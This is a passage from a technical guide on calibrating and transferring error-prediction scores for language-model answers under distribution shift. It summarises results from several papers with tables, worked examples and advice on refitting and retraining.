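| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The number of confident errors rose 10-fold to 35-fold, partly because the models became confident more often, including when they were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose only 3-fold to 10-fold. Some of the paper's counts also differ between comparisons, with the increase for Qwen3-8B given as 35-fold in one and 10-fold in another.

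When the post-trained Qwen3-8B's confidence is above 0.95, a quarter of its answers are wrong. The overall ordering doesn't show how serious this is, since just splitting the answers at 0.95 still gives an AUROC of 0.74.

The usual scores don't help much within the confident group. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for the Qwen model, because the models usually repeated the same wrong answer. The entropy of the output probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Refusing the least confident fifth of the group raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

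Converting the scores into probabilities would express these risks accurately, but separating the errors from the right answers takes better signals. Linear probes on the hidden states of a post-trained Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on confident answers, after training on roughly 3,200 of them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* also found that adding a correctness probe to entropy generally improved both error detection and selective prediction.

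The company should therefore look separately at the safest fifth of its test answers. Even if none of those 20 answers is wrong, the true error rate among such answers could be as high as 14%.

### Common symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC in training, much lower in testing | The scorer has memorised its training answers | Try a simpler scorer or a stronger penalty on large weights |
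| Good AUROC, poor Brier score | The shift or slope is wrong | Compare the average stated risk with the error rate, then refit on held-out answers |
| Low ECE, AUROC near 0.5 | Every answer gets roughly the average risk | Look at the spread of the outputs and add signals |
| Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% | Isotonic regression had too few answers | Count the answers behind each end step, or use Platt scaling |
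| Negative Platt slope | The score is reversed or carries little information | Check the sign of the score and its AUROC on held-out answers |
| Good calibration overall, poor on one topic | Topics need different shifts | Compare stated risk with the error rate for each topic |
| Good AUROC, many errors among the safest answers | The signals miss confident errors | Measure the error rate in the safest fifth and try hidden-state signals |
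| No gain over the cross-entropy scorer | The signals, not the ranking loss, account for the improvement | Keep the cross-entropy scorer, which is simpler |

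## How well the scores hold up on different data

So far, the company's test answers have come from the same stream of questions as its training answers. Suppose it now takes on business customers, starts receiving questions in Spanish, or gets a newer version of the language model from its supplier. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the scorer and the data it scores in use. A shift can change how common errors are, which questions come in, and how the signals relate to errors. Real shifts usually combine these changes, but we take them one at a time because each harms the scores in a different way.

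### When only the error rate changes

The AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one, so it doesn't change when errors become rarer, as long as the signals for wrong answers and for right answers each keep the same distribution.

The probabilities do change. By Bayes' rule,

odds of error for an answer = likelihood ratio × overall odds of error.

If an answer's signals are three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, their likelihood ratio is 3. When half of all answers are wrong, the overall odds of error are 1 to 1, so this answer's odds are 3 to 1 and its chance of error is 75%. When a tenth are wrong, the overall odds are 1 to 9, so this answer's odds are 3 to 9 and its chance of error is 25%.

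To correct the scores for a new overall error rate, the company adds the same constant to the log-odds of each answer's stated risk. The constant is the log-odds of the new error rate minus the log-odds of the old one, so the company only needs to find the new error rate. If the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the constant is −1.35. A stated risk of 50% then becomes 21%, and a stated risk of 20% becomes 6%. To refuse answers with more than a 20% chance of error, the company should refuse those with a stated risk above 49%.

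### When only the mix of questions changes

If the new data differs only in how often some signals appear, an answer with given signals is as likely to be wrong as before. A scorer that has learned the true log-odds therefore gives correct probabilities without recalibration.

A scorer's AUROC can change on new data even if its probabilities remain accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 10% chance of error and half have a 50% chance. A scorer that tells the two kinds apart has an AUROC of 0.74. If business customers ask harder questions, so that 90% of answers are of the riskier kind, the AUROC falls to 0.57 even though the 10% and 50% estimates are still right. A lower AUROC on new data therefore doesn't prove that the scorer has failed. Comparing it with a scorer trained on the new data is more informative.

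Real scorers miss some of the factors that affect the chance of error, so a change in the mix of questions affects how accurate the probabilities are. In the earlier example, a curve fitted to equal numbers of billing and delivery answers gave both a 40% chance of error, the average of 60% for billing and 20% for delivery. If delivery questions grow to 90% of the total, the same score corresponds to a 24% chance of error, even though the risk on each topic hasn't changed.

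One remedy is importance weighting, which counts each training answer in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the new data. In symbols, for kinds of answer x with average loss L(x),

Σ new(x) L(x) = Σ old(x) × [new(x)/old(x)] × L(x),

so minimising the weighted loss on old data is the same as minimising the ordinary loss on new data. In the example, delivery answers get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and billing answers 0.2, and the weighted error rate comes out at the correct 24%. The method needs no new labels, but it needs overlap. If the new questions are of a kind that never appeared in training, there is nothing to give extra weight to.

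Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge whether an answer is correct and state a confidence between 0 and 1. They fitted a curve to those confidences on one task, such as mathematics or summarisation, and tested it on another. In a simulation built so that weighting should matter, weighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks, the score was 0.362 with and without weighting. A simple classifier could tell one task's questions from another's almost perfectly, so the data used to fit the curve contained hardly anything that resembled the test data.

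### When the signals mean something different

The third kind of shift can ruin both the ordering and the probabilities. In an example by Afrin and Shihab, a model gives half its answers 25% confidence and the other half 75%, and on the old data these figures match how often the answers are right. On the new data the two accuracies swap, so answers with 25% confidence are right 75% of the time and vice versa. The model's overall accuracy stays at 50% and the distribution of scores is unchanged, so neither can be used to detect the shift. But the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5, and the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

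They also prove that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee a fix for the calibration. Suppose all the new answers look alike, and either 25% or 75% of them are right. Any single probability a method assigns to them will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

A score's ranking can reverse completely from one dataset to another. As an earlier section showed, the answer probability of one small Qwen model ranked answers well on TriviaQA but backwards on PopQA.

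### Scorers trained with a pairwise term

Srey and colleagues fitted Truth Anchoring's curves on one set of questions and tested them on two others, using Ministral-3-8B. They did the same with CUE, which predicts errors from the text of the question and has no pairwise term. The table gives the change from the raw scores, averaged over the scores they tested. Positive changes in AUROC and negative changes in ECE are improvements.

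| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Truth Anchoring | AUROC, CUE | ECE, Truth Anchoring | ECE, CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | SciQ | +0.050 | +0.013 | −0.198 | −0.016 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | +0.002 | +0.062 | −0.094 | −0.037 |
| SciQ | TriviaQA | +0.012 | −0.037 | −0.145 | −0.224 |
| SciQ | PopQA | −0.060 | −0.041 | −0.186 | −0.119 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | +0.002 | +0.004 | −0.065 | −0.085 |
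| PopQA | SciQ | −0.003 | −0.014 | −0.144 | −0.136 |

Calibration improved in all 12 cases. Truth Anchoring lowered the ECE by 13.88 percentage points on average, which is 63% of the improvement from training and testing on the same dataset.

Truth Anchoring's gain in ordering almost disappeared when the training and test data differed. Its AUROC rose by an average of 0.04 points, compared with 3.77 when the data matched. The paper gives the average as +0.24, but that is the sum of the six changes. For CUE, it gives an average change of −0.23 points.

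The largest drop in average AUROC across the ten scores, 6.04 points, came from training on SciQ and testing on PopQA. An increasing curve can't change the AUROC, so some of the curves must have decreased over at least part of their range. A likely cause is CoE-R, the hidden-state score, which has a raw AUROC of 0.349 on SciQ and 0.724 on PopQA. A curve that reversed it to suit SciQ would reduce its AUROC on PopQA to about 0.276, which would lower the average by 4.5 points. Allowing only increasing curves would prevent such drops, but it would also lose the gains that come from reversing a bad score.

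Srey and colleagues didn't test transfer with and without the pairwise term, so their results don't show whether it helped. The best evidence that a ranking term helps on unfamiliar data is still the earlier test of Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking, though its term doesn't compare wrong answers with right ones. LitCab's term does, but LitCab did worse than CCPS on unfamiliar exam questions. Jin and colleagues trained a separate adaptive-margin network for each dataset, so their main results are for familiar data.

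### Scorers trained without pairs

Researchers know far more about scorers trained on one answer at a time, mostly with cross-entropy, than about scorers trained on pairs. The single-answer results are relevant here because both kinds of scorer are trained to produce the same ordering and can use the same signals.

Kapoor and colleagues ran early tests on Llama 2 and Mistral models. Their training data contained almost no social science, yet their adapters did about as well on social-science questions as on other subjects. Adapters trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on open-ended ones, where they beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. A probe on unchanged hidden states did not transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The probe's failure is more relevant to the company's scorer, which also uses a frozen model.

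They also found that Mistral 7B could learn to predict Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B could. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the answering model, did about as well as the probe. Much of what a probe learns may therefore be about the questions and answers rather than the model's own uncertainty, which would make the probe more dependent on the questions staying the same.

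Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained a network of about 10 million parameters to estimate, from a frozen model's attention weights and token probabilities, whether each claim in a long answer is unsupported. They trained it with cross-entropy on biographies written by Mistral 7B, then tested it on seven other topics. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. For random scores, this area equals the share of claims that are unsupported.

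| Topic | Random scores | Best untrained score | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Unsupported claims were rarer on the new topics, which by itself lowers this measure. A rough way to adjust for this is to calculate how much of the gap between random and perfect scores each method closed. The network did worse on the new topics but stayed well ahead. It closed 52% of the gap on biographies and 35% on average elsewhere, compared with 30% and 15% for the best untrained score.

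The choice of signals seems to matter more on new kinds of data than on familiar data. *From Signals to Transfer* compares 19 kinds of signal using linear probes trained with cross-entropy. Raw hidden states and attention weights were among the best on familiar benchmarks, but much of their advantage disappeared on new ones, especially when the question format also changed. More compact signals, such as the highest token probabilities or measures of how spread out the internal states are, held up better. Larger networks generally transferred worse than linear probes. Shelmanov and colleagues also found that networks trained on hidden states started to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while those trained on attention weights could be trained for ten passes without overfitting.

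Neither approach is dependable on very different data. *From Signals to Transfer* applied probes trained on short benchmark answers to claims in long answers, and several combinations of signal and topic performed close to chance. For Gemma and Llama models, untrained scores were often as good or better.

### Later versions of the same model

A new version of the language model changes which answers are wrong even if the questions stay the same. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained confidence adapters on snapshots saved early in the models' training, attached them to later snapshots, and compared them with adapters trained on those later snapshots.

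They also looked separately at questions that one late snapshot answered correctly and another answered wrongly. A scorer that only recognises hard questions can't do well on these, because both snapshots answer the same question. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA. The last column is for a rule that ignores the answer and always gives the later snapshot more confidence.

| Model | All questions, early adapter | All questions, late adapter | Changed questions, early adapter | Changed questions, late adapter | Changed questions, simple rule |
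|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Marin 8B | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.783 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.688 | 0.827 | 0.712 |

The early adapters score well across all questions, but so does a simple rule that reuses an old snapshot's confidence for the same question without looking at the new answer (AUROC 0.83 to 0.84). On the changed questions, the early adapter for Olmo 3 32B did worse than this rule.

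Training one adapter on several early snapshots raised Marin's AUROC on changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 but made almost no difference for the smaller Olmo model. Agreement among the model's most likely answers, a score that requires no training, had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 on all questions, at least as good as the early adapters.

Adapters also transferred much better to later snapshots of a model than to earlier ones. For Olmo 3 7B, an adapter trained on a snapshot from 10% of the way through training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the final model itself. The adapter trained on the final model had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% snapshot. This is convenient because updates replace a model with a later version. But these snapshots share an architecture and a training run. If the company's supplier switches to an unrelated model,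 a probe on the old hidden states is useless and the company has to train a new one.

### Does the ordering survive better than the probabilities?

The derivations above support the common assumption that the ranking of the scores holds up on new data, but only when the shift is a change in the overall error rate. When the mix of questions changes, AUROC can fall even though the probabilities remain correct.

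*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) tested the assumption across languages. They trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions, then used it on five other languages without further training. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on two sets of questions, with the hidden states at the end of the answer as the probe's input.

| Language | AUROC, MKQA | ECE, MKQA | AUROC, Global-MMLU | ECE, Global-MMLU |
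|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The Russian results on Global-MMLU fit the assumption. The AUROC fell by only 0.06, but the ECE rose to 0.42. The model got 22% of these questions right, so a calibration error that large must come mostly from overconfidence. Predicting 22% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.17, while the probe's was 0.39.

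Japanese on MKQA is a counterexample. The ECE was only slightly worse than in French, but the AUROC fell to 0.64, compared with about 0.87 for a probe trained on Japanese. The modest ECE is weak evidence that the scores held up, because the model got only 12% of these questions right, and giving every answer a score of 0 would have produced an ECE of 0.12.

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ordering gets worse as languages become less related, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between them. But differences in accuracy can't fully explain the changes in calibration. On MKQA, the model was equally accurate in French and Spanish, yet the ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20. On Global-MMLU, accuracy fell by only five points between French and Russian.

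Truth Anchoring's results fit the assumption if we compare training on the target dataset with transfer from another. The average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.706, while the ECE nearly doubled, from 0.099 to 0.180. The results for the judges in Afrin and Shihab's study are harder to interpret. Their AUROCs differed by 0.117 on average between tasks, but each task had only 24 test questions, so chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

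A confidence score can also rank right answers above wrong ones little better than chance. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, asked Qwen2.5-32B multiple-choice medical questions and used the gap between its two highest option probabilities as a raw confidence score, without training a scorer. On MedQA, which has questions from the US medical licensing exam, the model got 72% right and the AUROC was 0.781. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each, it got 15% right and the AUROC was 0.506.

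Reversing the scores, reshaping their ranks, and weighting questions by their resemblance to MedQA never raised the AUROC above 0.507. The paper is inconsistent about the AUROC before these changes, giving 0.45 elsewhere for the same signal and 0.391 on a subset of 200 questions, but none of these figures suggests a reliable score. Five larger models stated their confidence on 200 questions from each set. Three had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.87 on MedQA, which fell to between 0.53 and 0.61 on MedXpertQA. The other two were already close to chance on MedQA.

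The ordering of the scores often holds on similar questions, but it may not hold when the questions are much harder or in a very different language.

### Refitting the probabilities

If the scorer still ranks examples well on the new data, the company can keep it and refit only the conversion to probabilities. Afrin and Shihab compared several ways to refit this conversion for eight small judge models. Temperature scaling here is Platt scaling without the shift. Each method's Brier score in the table is the raw average plus that method's average change.

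| Conversion | Labels from the new task | Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling from one other task | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature from one other task | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature from all other tasks | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Error-rate correction, unlabelled data | 0 | 0.437 | 49% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature on the new task | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |

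The best method used 16 labels from the new task, but it barely beat forecasting 50% for every answer, which would score 0.25. The raw confidences were extreme and often wrong, and most of the benefit probably came from moving them towards 50%.

The results are more encouraging for stronger judges. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels cut the Brier score from 0.299 to 0.181, while Platt scaling fitted on another task raised it to 0.317. Some of the improvement from the new labels may just come from learning each task's error rate.

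The error-rate correction in the table uses unlabelled data. It starts from a guess at the new error rate, adjusts every probability to match, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In a simulation where only the error rate changed, it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real tasks it made the results worse, because more than the error rate had changed. The company should use it only if it has good reason to think that the questions and the meaning of the signals have not changed.

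A few labels are therefore more useful than a large unlabelled sample, but 16 is very few. If the new scores are spread like those in the earlier Platt scaling example, a shift fitted to 16 answers has a standard error of about 0.64. An answer with a true risk of 20% could then have a stated risk anywhere from 7% to 47%. With so little data, the company should keep the old slope and refit only the shift.

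Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between two tasks is a poor predictor of when an old conversion will fail. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. They also built a formal test that gives a guaranteed minimum for the calibration error, but it detected only 13% of the failures, even with 1,024 labels per task.

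A simpler check is to compare the average stated risk with the actual error rate, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between them. If the scorer gives business customers' answers an average risk of 15% and staff find that 30% are wrong, the ECE is at least 0.15. A small gap doesn't show that the scores are well calibrated, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

### When to retrain

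Refitting the curve can't restore the ordering of the scores if the change in the data has destroyed it. A single refitted curve also can't correct changes in opposite directions. If billing answers have become riskier and delivery answers safer, each group needs its own adjustment.

The company should therefore begin by grading about 100 randomly chosen answers from the new customers. If 30 are wrong, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to tell a working scorer from a useless one. If the scorer ranks the answers well, the company can refit the shift using the same answers. If not, it needs more labels and a new scorer. In *From Signals to Transfer*, probes became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled answers from the target task.

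Adding the old labelled answers to the new ones may help, but the gains from mixed training data vary. When Shelmanov and colleagues added six more topics to their biographies, results on the remaining topic improved by less than 0.01 on average. Using several snapshots helped Marin much more.

Mixing sources also creates a problem specific to pairwise training. If the company combines equal numbers of trivia answers, 10% of them wrong, and mathematics answers, 50% of them wrong, more than half of all wrong-right pairs compare a wrong mathematics answer with a right trivia answer. The scorer can then lower its loss a lot just by recognising mathematics, which doesn't help if the next dataset is all mathematics. Pairing answers only within each source removes this shortcut, just as pairing answers to the same question removes the effect of its difficulty. Each source, including any new one,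 then needs its own shift.

If the supplier has replaced the language model, the old grades apply to answers that the new model may no longer give. The company should run the same questions through the new model and grade the new answers. Grading will be quicker this time because staff have already looked up the facts.
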